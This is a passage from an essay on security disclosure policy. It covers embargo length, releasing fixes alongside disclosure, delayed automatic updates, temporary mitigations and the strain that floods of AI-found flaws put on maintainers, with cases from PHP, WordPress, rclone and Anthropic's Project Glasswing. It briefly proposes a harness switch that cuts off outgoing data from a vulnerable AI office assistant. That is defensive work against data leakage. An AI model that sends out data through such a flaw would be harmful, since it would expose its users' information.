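jefftk favours very short embargoes that become shorter as AI speeds up both attacks and repairs. This makes sense for a project that can fix and ship its own software. For PHP, a better approach might be to require an acknowledgement within days, then set the length of the embargo according to how many suppliers need time to prepare. In either case, the participants should agree in advance on what to do if the flaw leaks.

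Releasing the fix with the disclosure is safer than publishing the proposed change first and issuing the update a week later. But developers then have to work on the fix in private, and some open-source projects test every change in public. Even a well-timed release helps only people who can install it. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that one volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no update on the day of the release, and that PHP no longer supports versions 8.1 and earlier. The PHP team published small fixes for three older versions, but users had to build them from source or get them from a supplier.

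Automatic updates can remove much of this delay. WordPress turned on forced updates for affected installations it still supported. But an automatic system will install a malicious update as quickly as a real fix. Willison therefore recommends waiting a few days before upgrading the packages a program depends on, so that others have time to spot an attack. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the backdoored version of LiteLLM. An organisation could exempt verified security fixes from the waiting period, but it would need a reliable way to verify them, because an attacker can also call an update a security fix.

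Temporary protections help people who can't update immediately. When PHP disclosed its flaws, Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, already had rules that blocked the known attack routes for all its customers, including those on free plans. PHP also suggested changes to its settings, but warned that they only reduced the exposure. One of those changes later helped against another flaw, so users who had kept it didn't need to do anything more until the next release.

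These measures can also disrupt normal work. Blocking the vulnerable WordPress feature stopped the normal page editor from working, according to the Regional Security Operations Center. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking PHP systems offline if they couldn't fix them right away. That is reasonable for an old website that is no longer needed, but harder for a hospital's appointment system.

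For the office assistant, a switch in the harness that turns off all outgoing data would be more reliable than a network filter. The vendor should build and test that switch before disclosure, then send it to customers with the advisory if the full fix isn't ready. Customers would lose some useful features for a few days.

### How many fixes maintainers can handle

All of these remedies depend on people having time to prepare a fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much faster flaws can be reported than fixed. Six weeks after the project launched, Anthropic said that researchers and partners had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Risky Bulletin reports that 6,202 of them had confirmed or suspected severity ratings of high or critical. Reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 of those, and developers had patched almost 100.

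That is about one patch for every 15 confirmed flaws. If developers had continued at the same average pace, patching the other 1,400 would have taken about a year and a half. The real pace may have been much faster, because these figures date from late May and many of the reports were new. Developers in different projects can also work in parallel. But Anthropic expected the number of confirmed flaws to reach as many as 3,900.

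Publishing every AI-discovered flaw would be a mistake. If Anthropic had released details of all the confirmed flaws in May, attackers could have studied more than 1,000 serious, unpatched vulnerabilities. Bachmeyer's advice to treat such flaws as public makes more sense as a reason to repair the most dangerous ones first, without assuming that a 90-day embargo will keep them secret.

Smaller projects face the same problem. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in August that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters contained something worth investigating. He had to wait three to four weeks for CVE numbers that used to take two or three days, so he released fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes. A shorter embargo would leave more fixes without a number at first, so some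 scanners could miss them.

On the mailing list, Lucas Holt suggested that anyone who uses AI to find a flaw and makes it public should at least use AI to propose a patch. This could save maintainers some work, but they would still have to review the patch carefully. In Shen and colleagues' tests, many AI-written patches stopped the original exploit but failed stricter checks.

Willison's own data-publishing tool, Datasette, gives a better idea of how long careful work can take. He and Alex Garcia audited it with three AI models, then spent almost a week working together on the fixes. For most issues, one of them wrote a test that exposed the flaw and the other wrote the repair. On that basis, a small team fixing the office assistant might reasonably ask the finder for a week or two. If the flaw leaked before the team finished, the vendor would need to turn off the affected features immediately.
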